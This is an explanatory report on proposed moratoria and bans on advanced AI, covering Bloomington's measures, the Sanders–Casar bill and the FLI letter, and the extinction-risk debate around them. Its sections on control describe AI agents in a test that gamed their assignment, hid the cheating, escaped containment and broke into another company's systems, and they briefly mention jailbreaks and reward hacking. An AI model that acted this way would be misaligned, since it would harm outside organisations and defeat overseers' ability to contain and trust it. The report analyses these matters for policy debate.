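# Proposals for a moratorium on advanced AI development: local and national measures, their reasons and their feasibility

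## What is being proposed, and in what legal forms

A moratorium on advanced AI development would halt work on AI systems above some level of capability. Since 2023, scientists, campaign groups, a city council in Indiana and members of the US Congress have proposed versions of one. They all worry that companies may build systems people cannot control, but they disagree about what should stop, for how long, and whether to request it in a letter or require it by law.

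### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Such a system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and repair its software about as well as the staff who do those jobs now. *Superintelligence*, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means a system that greatly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, roughly as a chess engine, which can do nothing else, beats every human player.

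Journalists usually distinguish AGI from superintelligence and treat superintelligence as the more advanced, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) does. The people drafting proposals are less consistent. *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a resolution of the Common Council in Bloomington, Indiana, describes AGI as a system that would match and then surpass human abilities in all domains, which covers both levels. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of their federal bill to ban superintelligence, counts as superintelligent any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matches people would ordinarily be called AGI.

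*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. An alignment failure made news in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running a safety exercise with more than a thousand AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). Some of the agents escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that these agents were looking for answers to their assignment, and that they tried to hide the cheating while acknowledging to one another that it violated their instructions.

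A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the term covers different models over time. In March 2023 it applied to OpenAI's GPT-4. By September 2026 it applied instead to Astra, a later OpenAI model.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which then do the same. For example, a model might write and test the training code for its successor, which then does that job better for the next model. After a few rounds, people may contribute little. Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026) reports that Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote Bloomington's measures, described this to his colleagues as an "intelligence explosion" that no one can control.

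*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Some lawmakers use it to set a *compute threshold*, the amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill as 10²⁵ operations, which a new cabinet secretary would adjust every year. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that threshold in less than twelve days if they ran together at full speed.

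### What "ban" can mean

Newspapers use "ban" for halts that end in different ways. The simplest is a pause of fixed length, which lapses unless somebody acts. Nashville, Tennessee, stopped taking new data centre applications for six months. NewsChannel 5's *Nashville data center moratorium ends as Metro Council advances new regulation* describes that pause expiring in December 2026 while local groups pressed for more time. Tulsa's council voted to extend its own data centre moratorium to 31 March, according to KJRH's *Council extends data center moratorium* (2026). In Minneapolis, the mayor vetoed the rules that the council wanted in place after its moratorium, and the council failed to override him the day before the moratorium was due to end, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override Mayor Frey's vetoes* (2026).

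A moratorium can instead last until a specified condition, its *exit condition*, is met. If nobody acts, the halt continues rather than lapses. The Sanders–Casar bill contains such a moratorium. According to The Standard, it would stop development of advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. If Congress passed the bill but then declined to fund the department, the pause would, on this wording, continue indefinitely.

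How long a moratorium lasts therefore depends largely on how hard its condition is to meet. Staffing a department is an ordinary administrative task. Bloomington's council, however, asked for a moratorium on AGI development "unless AGI safety is guaranteed", meaning that AGI would not present an extinction risk. Engineers seldom guarantee anything in that sense, so the clause, read strictly, could be a request for a permanent halt.

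A prohibition has no end date, so only repeal can end it. The same federal bill includes both a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced systems below that level, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A prohibition can also be written to make repeal harder. An early version of Bloomington's ordinance would have required 95 percent of eligible voters to agree before the city could lift its ban, but the council removed that clause, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*.

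Some texts fall between these types. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence (reproduced in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories ask for a "prohibition" that governments could lift once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, says it is neither a ban nor "even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the intention, but until the conditions are met, the practical effect on a company that wanted to build superintelligence would be the same as a ban's.

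Below, "moratorium" and "pause" mean a halt that is meant to end, on a date or on a condition. "Prohibition" and "ban" mean a halt with no end date, even if there is a stated condition for lifting it.

### What a measure would stop

An AI system passes through several stages, and a halt can fall on any of them.

Research comes first. It is the study of methods, often at universities, and may or may not lead to a product. Few of the proposals clearly cover research, although reports about them often say they do. The distinction matters in Bloomington, a university town, where Indiana Public Media described the city's June resolution as opposing AGI *research*, although the operative clause concerns AGI *development*.

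Training is the stage at which developers feed data through a model until it acquires its abilities. It requires a lot of hardware, which makes it a more visible target. In its open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) copied that passage into the findings of a draft bill on data centres. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems (fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on an existing model).

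Deployment means putting a finished system into service for others. Bloomington's ordinance would have prohibited the distribution and deployment of superintelligence within city limits, Askins (2026) reports in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*. A company in another state could still have trained any system it wanted.

Use is what customers do with the system afterwards. Bloomington's council removed possible fines on users before it passed the ordinance, and Rollo said that developers and deployers had always been the target. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the federal bill would forbid acquiring a superintelligent system as well as developing, deploying or distributing one. A proposal in Portland for a year-long AI moratorium seems to be about the city government's own use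 of AI, but the evidence for that is weak because it comes from an opponent's letter to the council, *Opposition to Proposed Chapter 34.20* (Owendoff, 2026).

Finally, a government can restrict the construction of data centres, which house the chips on which companies train and run their models, instead of regulating the software. Cities already have powers over land and construction, and many local governments have used them to restrict data centres, often citing local concerns such as water, noise and the electricity supply. However, a halt in one city does not prevent a company from building in another. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would apply the same method to the whole country.

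### The legal instruments, from weakest to strongest

An open letter is not legally binding. Its list of signatories is meant to embarrass companies or persuade politicians to act. The 2023 letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

A council resolution is a formal statement of a council's opinion. It carries the authority of an elected body, which a letter does not, but it binds no company. In five of the six operative sections of its June 2026 resolution, Bloomington's council urges officials to learn about the technology, other towns to join in, and federal representatives to investigate, legislate and negotiate abroad. The sixth section contains the only order, which requires the city clerk to send copies to the President, the governor and the legislators.

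An ordinance is a law that a city or county makes for its own territory and usually enforces with fines. Bloomington's fines were $2,500 a day, which Rollo himself said would not trouble OpenAI. He hoped that hundreds of cities would copy the text and so force legislators at higher levels of government to respond. Because an ordinance is law, it needs more than a single council vote. Indiana gives the mayor ten days to sign or return it, and if she does neither, it counts as vetoed. The council can override her with a two-thirds vote, which in Bloomington means six of nine members, as the B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure* explains in covering an earlier dispute over a street.

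Bloomington's mayor, Kerry Thomson, signed the resolution but vetoed the ordinance. In Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she acknowledges risks from AI but says that "passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle." She meant that a city has to be able to identify violations, show that it has authority over them, and enforce the rule.

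Cities have limited legal authority. Many have *home rule*, the power a state gives its cities to legislate on local matters without specific permission. But local and state laws are subject to *pre-emption*, which occurs when the law of a higher level of government displaces them. A state statute can override a city ordinance, and a valid federal statute can override both.

A federal statute binds every person and company under US jurisdiction, and federal agencies and courts enforce it. Federal tools can also be much heavier, as the Sanders–Casar bill shows. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) lists a new Department of Artificial Intelligence among the bill's main parts. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face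 what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which Tom's Guide describes as including the loss of authorization to operate. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November 2026.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and each state then has to impose the rule on its own companies through domestic law. There is no world police force to compel a state that cheats, so the parties rely on *verification*, which means checking that each party is doing what it promised, and on whatever pressure they can apply to one that isn't. Bloomington's council asked for international agreements, and the Sanders–Casar bill would make them an aim of US policy. So far, an agreement to stop superintelligence exists only as a draft.

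### Where AI stands in late 2026

People disagree about how close AGI and superintelligence are. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. In November Rollo told Bloomington's council that superintelligence "hasn't yet arrived" but could soon. Indiana Public Media counts Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University who works on cybersecurity, among the experts who think AGI has already been reached. Cate thinks the terms are so malleable that a blanket ban on AGI only creates confusion.

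The figures Bloomington's council collected for its resolution show the pace of AI development better than its present state. The council cites OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.43 months. It says the series ends in 2019, but this cannot be right because the OpenAI post it cites is from May 2018. A 300,000-fold increase takes about eighteen doublings, or a little over five years at that rate, which fits the earlier date. The council also cites a 22 May 2026 analysis of surveys, expert opinion and prediction markets, according to which AGI could arrive within the next few years. Such forecasts vary widely and deserve caution.

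In 2026, warnings about AI began to come from the companies themselves, along with reports of actual incidents. In June Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, said it favoured a pause in AI development to keep people from losing control of the technology. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July. By early September, according to Sanders' office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their systems escaped human control and hacked into other companies. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on the day of Astra's release.

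### The cases by date

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter asking for a pause of at least six months.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, releases a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **2023:** Rollo withdraws a first Bloomington resolution, as told in The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*.
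- **2025:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the Statement on Superintelligence.
- **25 March 2026:** Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announce a national halt to data centre construction, in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.
- **10 June 2026:** Bloomington's council adopts its resolution on AGI, 9–0.
- **3 September 2026:** Sanders and Casar announce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
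- **23 and 24 September 2026:** They introduce it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.
- **29 October 2026:** Portland's council president, Jamie Dunphy, argues for a year-long AI moratorium in committee.
- **4 November 2026:** Bloomington's council passes its superintelligence ordinance, 7–0.
- **19 November 2026:** Mayor Thomson vetoes the ordinance.
- **2 December 2026:** Tulsa's council extends its data centre moratorium.
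- **December 2026:** Nashville's six-month halt on data centre applications expires.

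## The argument from extinction risk, and the objections to it

The main reason campaigners give for halting work on superintelligence is that it could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make this case at length. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. In steps, the argument is:

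1. Developers are trying to build AI systems that exceed people at every cognitive task.
2. Nobody has a method that reliably keeps such a system under human control.
3. Losing control of one could be irreversible and could kill everyone.
4. Competition prevents any one developer from stopping, because its rivals would carry on.
5. Governments should therefore halt development until developers can show that they control what they build.

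The most important claim in the argument is that losing control of AI could kill everyone. Early cars were dangerous and their makers competed too, but governments let people drive them and wrote rules as accidents happened. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, accepts that approach for most AI, but not for superintelligence, because he thinks the first serious accident could be the last. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, disputed this when the two debated a ban in late 2025 on *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball accepted that dangerous systems are physically possible, but said he had seen no persuasive account of how extinction would work "mechanically".

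### What developers are aiming at, and why they keep going

Few people dispute that developers are aiming past human ability. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies say so themselves. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In the same month Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic appeared as co-authors, beside the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, of a paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

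It is much less clear whether they will succeed soon. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports a combined forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the same group, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in December 2024, the date moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 percent thought AGI already existed, while 52 percent thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. A late date would weaken the case for acting this year, but it would not remove the case for acting before superintelligence exists.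 Tegmark says his concern is the same whether that takes three years or ten.

Scher and colleagues describe competition as a collective action problem. Each company might prefer that all of them stop, but a company that stops alone loses its position and barely reduces the danger. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first". The same reasoning applies to countries, which is why some campaigners want a treaty.

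As stated, though, the claim is too strong. Insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he was open to slowing down, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had publicly called for slower development. So companies can at least slow down under pressure, but this doesn't show whether one would stop entirely while its rivals continued.

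### Control, and the agents that left their tests

Scher and colleagues are pessimistic about control because of how developers make these systems. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, so engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights what the model will do in a situation unlike its training, or edit the weights to give it a chosen goal.

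Developers also fail at easier versions of the problem. Users still find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developer tried to prevent. Models still "reward hack", which means getting a good score in a way the developer did not intend. These failures show that control is poor now, but not that nobody will find a method in time, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend that claim.

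The best-known evidence is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Insider.gr reports that the OpenAI researchers who ran the test did not know the break-in was happening. On 26 August METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the exercise was scored, whereas early press accounts said they were trying to steal the answers.

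According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had also breached three real organisations during tests the company had misconfigured. A malicious software package from one of those models ran on 15 systems.

These incidents are strong evidence that leading developers cannot yet contain their agents reliably, even when the agents are well short of superintelligence and the developer is running a test. They also show large numbers of agents cooperating in ways nobody planned. But the agents were pursuing a test score, and neither METR's account nor the press reports describe them trying to gain lasting power or hurt anyone. People eventually found out and intervened. Part of the fault also lay in how people had set up the tests, which is a security problem with ordinary remedies. The incidents therefore support the claim about control much more than the claim that losing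 control would be fatal.

### How losing control could kill everyone

Scher and colleagues describe two routes to extinction. A superintelligent system might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a competitor. Or it might pursue a goal that does not include human survival and, as a side effect, destroy what people need to live.

In Tegmark's version, if machines did every job better than people, including mining, research and building robot factories, they could reproduce without human help, and people would have no further say in what happened. Hinton's examples are closer to present technology. He told the BBC that AI could design "very nasty" viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks, or cause chaos just by talking to people.

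Ball answers that he can trace the steps to some disasters but not to extinction. In early 2024 he doubted that AI would help anyone make a biological weapon. He changed his mind after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned through problems at length, because he could now follow the path from a model that understands biology to a virus made in a laboratory and then to a pandemic. He went on to support SB 53, a California law aimed at such risks.

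Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, could not have predicted that it would cause babies to be born without arms or legs. That is a fair point about the limits of foresight, but it gives no reason to expect extinction in particular. The viruses and cyberattacks that Hinton describes could kill a great many people, but killing everyone is much harder. Tegmark's scenario depends on a robot economy that does not exist.

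### What researchers think the odds are

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts. For its 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. The researchers gave different groups different versions of the question about extinction risk. Respondents who received the most general version estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

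*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey the median rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to that survey and analysed the answers of 1,580.

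The 10 percent estimate covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. About nine in ten of those invited in 2024 did not reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

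AI Impacts defends its work in its *FAQ*, saying that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Grace and colleagues also checked for participation bias and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This check can compare groups with known characteristics, but it cannot easily show whether worried researchers were more willing to respond.

The wording of a question also strongly affects the answers. In 2023 the respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at all *tasks* by 2047, and that machines would be able to take over all *occupations* by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years. The 5 percent estimate is therefore not reliable to within a few points.

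A survey at University College London gave a very different impression. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3 percent named existential risk in answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which the team coded separately. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11 percent.

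The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about disinformation from day to day. A high estimate also does not necessarily lead to support for a halt. When AI Impacts asked its 2024 respondents which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent a slower one.

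Professional forecasters have also estimated the risk. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate as 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The chance of extinction must be lower, because most of humanity could survive such a catastrophe. An earlier tournament by the same institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

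IDM's headline refers to a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a "catastrophe" by 2030. That term includes outcomes milder than extinction, since a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would qualify.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the much higher estimates that several prominent researchers volunteered after Coxon resigned. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if governments did not regulate and companies did not slow down together. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of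 an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. These people know the systems well, and AI Impacts thinks its own sample has too few researchers from the leading companies. But they came forward because they were worried, so their figures cannot be taken as representative of their colleagues' views.

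When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the median answer was also 10.0 percent. He thinks the answers largely echo what people have written, since 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

### "Nobody knows how to estimate it"

Many critics think these probabilities have no sound basis. Ball said 0.01 percent when the debate's host asked for his estimate of doom, and later wrote that he had made the number up because he did not consider the concept serious. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Even Hinton, who told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

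The criticism is largely right, since there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate, and the surveys measure opinion. But it does not show that the risk is small, and it applies equally to estimates of 0.01 percent and 10 percent. Supporters of a halt can also make their case without a number. Tegmark wants the company to show that its product is safe, as drug makers must, so that nobody else has to prove it dangerous. Scher and colleagues note that regulators impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely than 10 percent. However, that comparison depends on a probability estimate for AI, and it is much less persuasive to someone who starts from Ball's figure.

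### What a ten-year delay could cost

If AI could cure diseases, people would die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that extinction would kill all of them. About 60 million people die each year, so 600 million would die in ten years. Let *p* be the chance of extinction without a pause, *r* the share of that risk which ten years of safety work would remove, and *f* the share of ordinary deaths which safe superintelligence would have prevented in those years. Counting only people alive today, the pause saves lives on balance if

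*p* × *r* × 8 billion > *f* × 600 million.

| Chance of extinction (*p*) | Risk the pause removes (*r*) | Deaths AI would prevent (*f*) | Expected lives saved by pausing | Lives lost to delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all | all | 800 million | 600 million | pause |
| 10% | half | all | 400 million | 600 million | no pause |
| 10% | half | a tenth | 400 million | 60 million | pause |
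| 0.1% | all | all | 8 million | 600 million | no pause |
| 0.1% | all | a tenth | 8 million | 60 million | no pause |

If the extinction risk is 0.1 percent, a pause leads to more deaths than it prevents, unless superintelligence would prevent fewer than about one death in 75. If the risk is 10 percent, the result depends on the other two assumptions, which people discuss much less. In particular, a pause that only postponed the same risk would save nobody, however large the risk was.

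The conclusion changes if future generations count. Suppose a trillion more people would live in later centuries if humanity survived. Even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of about a billion lives, more than the delay could cause under any assumption in the table. A very small risk would therefore justify a long pause, provided the pause reduced that risk. If future people don't count, the answer again depends on the size of the risk.

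The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the subject, now argues against long delay. Bengio has compared the present course to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects that comparison and likens developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, and he argues that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

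If the average person has 40 years left and safe superintelligence would raise that to 400, a launch with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone would leave average remaining life expectancy unchanged, because a tenth of 400 is 40. A launch with any lower risk would increase it.

That result depends on the 400 years, which is a guess about medicine that does not exist. It also depends on leaving out future people, as Bostrom himself stresses in the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online. He had planned to cover the impersonal view, which aims to minimise existential risk, but left it out for length, and he says other factors would matter to an overall answer. The mathematician Olle Häggström, writing as haggstrom in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another objection is that most of humanity has not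 agreed to take this risk, unlike a patient who agrees to surgery.

Tegmark replies that people can have much of the benefit without superintelligence. He would let companies keep building AI tools that people can control, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps in drug discovery, and self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save over a million lives a year. If he is right, *f* should include only the deaths that superintelligence would prevent and lesser AI would not, and far fewer people would die because of a delay. Ball doubts that the law can separate such tools from superintelligence. He says that a system that had solved the open problems of mathematics and sped up several sciences would be enormously useful, but would be banned under many definitions of superintelligence.

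### Whether anyone can show safety without building the system

Tegmark proposes regulating AI the way governments regulate medicines and aircraft. A drug company runs clinical trials, measures the benefits and side effects, and gives the results to independent experts, who decide whether the drug may be sold. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must show by calculation that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Under a similar system for AI, a translation program would face almost no requirements, while the developer of a very powerful system would have to show that it could keep the system under control. Tegmark expects that nobody could yet do this for superintelligence, in which case the rule would effectively ban it without naming it.

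He again used thalidomide as his example, wrongly saying that it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The US regulator kept the drug off the market at the time, and most of its roughly 10,000 known victims were born elsewhere. The actual history supports his argument better, because a requirement to show safety before sale protected Americans.

Ball objects that nobody can do the safety research on paper. He thinks researchers must build at least part of such a system and study it inside a constrained setting. A ban on building would therefore block the research that could justify lifting the ban.

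Ball also thinks the comparison with aircraft fails. The aviation regulator checks that turbine blades and hundreds of other parts meet technical standards, which engineers wrote after long experience with real aircraft. It does not require a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. He sees no similar list of parts to check for a system that can do almost anything. He would rather let companies release products, let courts award damages when something goes wrong, and turn the lessons into standards over a decade or more. He admits that lawsuits are little use against the worst disasters, because no company could pay the damages for a pandemic and no company would exist to be sued after human extinction.

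Tegmark has a partial answer. Drug makers test a new medicine on a few people before giving it to everyone, and developers could likewise test weaker systems and move up gradually. But the first trial of a drug endangers only its participants, while a trial of superintelligence limits the danger in this way only if the constrained setting contains the system. In July 2026, OpenAI's setting failed to contain much weaker systems. The incident also gives Ball some support, because developers learned about the weakness by building and testing agents.

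Ball and Tegmark are closer than the debate's title suggests. Ball said he would favour using a test for catastrophic misalignment if credible experts could write one down, and he expected companies to run it without a law. Tegmark wants companies to pass such a test before they build. No accepted test exists yet, so in practice they disagree about what companies may do until one does.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

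Chip factories could keep running during a pause on training, so critics of pauses warn of an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power that makes the next step larger when training resumes. If the world's supply of AI chips doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold during a five-year pause. Without the pause, developers would have used those chips to train a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and could have studied how each one failed. After the pause, a developer could make the whole jump in a single training run. Better algorithms would make the jump even larger if research on them continued.

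The objection has little force against a six-month pause, during which supply at that rate would grow by about 40 percent, but it is much stronger against a long halt that covers only the largest training runs. Scher and colleagues try to address it by also restricting research on algorithms and keeping large groups of chips in facilities that inspectors can monitor. But their plan tracks new chips without ending production, so hardware could still pile up. They also accept that models trained within their limit may become much more capable over time. Avoiding the jump would then depend on governments raising the limit slowly when the halt ended, just when companies would be pressing hardest to use what they had. A halt on data centre construction deals with the build-up more directly, though companies could store chips until the halt ended.

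### Who would control the technology

If safety research requires building at least parts of a superintelligent system, a ban has to exempt someone. Ball expects a "specially sanctioned group" to get the only licence, creating a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind", which he thinks could itself be dangerous. He also expects industries threatened by AI to capture any licensing body. They might, for example, get it to require that a model cause no job losses, a condition unrelated to extinction risk.

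Scher and colleagues concede part of this. They write that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the present course creates more. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives some support to their view of the present course. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. With no assumption about the speed of progress, the panel expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

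In the 272-person study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 23.5 percent of experts also put the centralisation of power among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. Neither result shows that a ban would be safer, because neither group compared a world with a ban to one without.

To make a single cartel less likely, the AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 would spread power across more companies and countries, slow research and force laboratories to be more open. But inspectors would have more organisations to watch, any one of which could break the agreement.

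## Open letters to the companies, and the pauses of 2026

Campaigners first asked the companies to pause, because a developer can stop a training run without waiting for a law. No leading company announced a pause in 2023. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their training, but each chose what to stop and when to resume.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was meant to include every leading developer and to be verifiable by outsiders. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the research institute he founded. Fortune (2023) counted just over 1,100 signatories at about that time, including Elon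 Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI.

The list of signatories soon included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). After the letter leaked, some people maliciously added the names of others who hadn't signed. Very few of the real signatories could pause anything themselves, since only a handful of companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4.

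The institute did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. It found it harder to define "more powerful than GPT-4", and suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of compute. But OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so its rivals could not have known the exact threshold.

Staff at the institute also accepted that six months was too short to write and agree on new rules. They hoped the companies would use the time to start coordinating, and suspected that the companies would like to pause but feared falling behind. Their precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar shows that scientists can pause voluntarily, but most of those biologists worked in universities on public money, and they were not competing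 to sell a product.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so the company may for a while have been doing what the signatories wanted without having agreed to it. Google released its Gemini models that December. Musk, who had signed the letter, founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that six months would be better than nothing, but called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use for training, and governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If he is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a developer that resumes work after six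 months faces the same danger as before.

Anthropic's chief executive objected for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares doing this research on weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the institute mainly wanted the time for companies and governments to agree on rules, and they could have begun that work while models were still weak.

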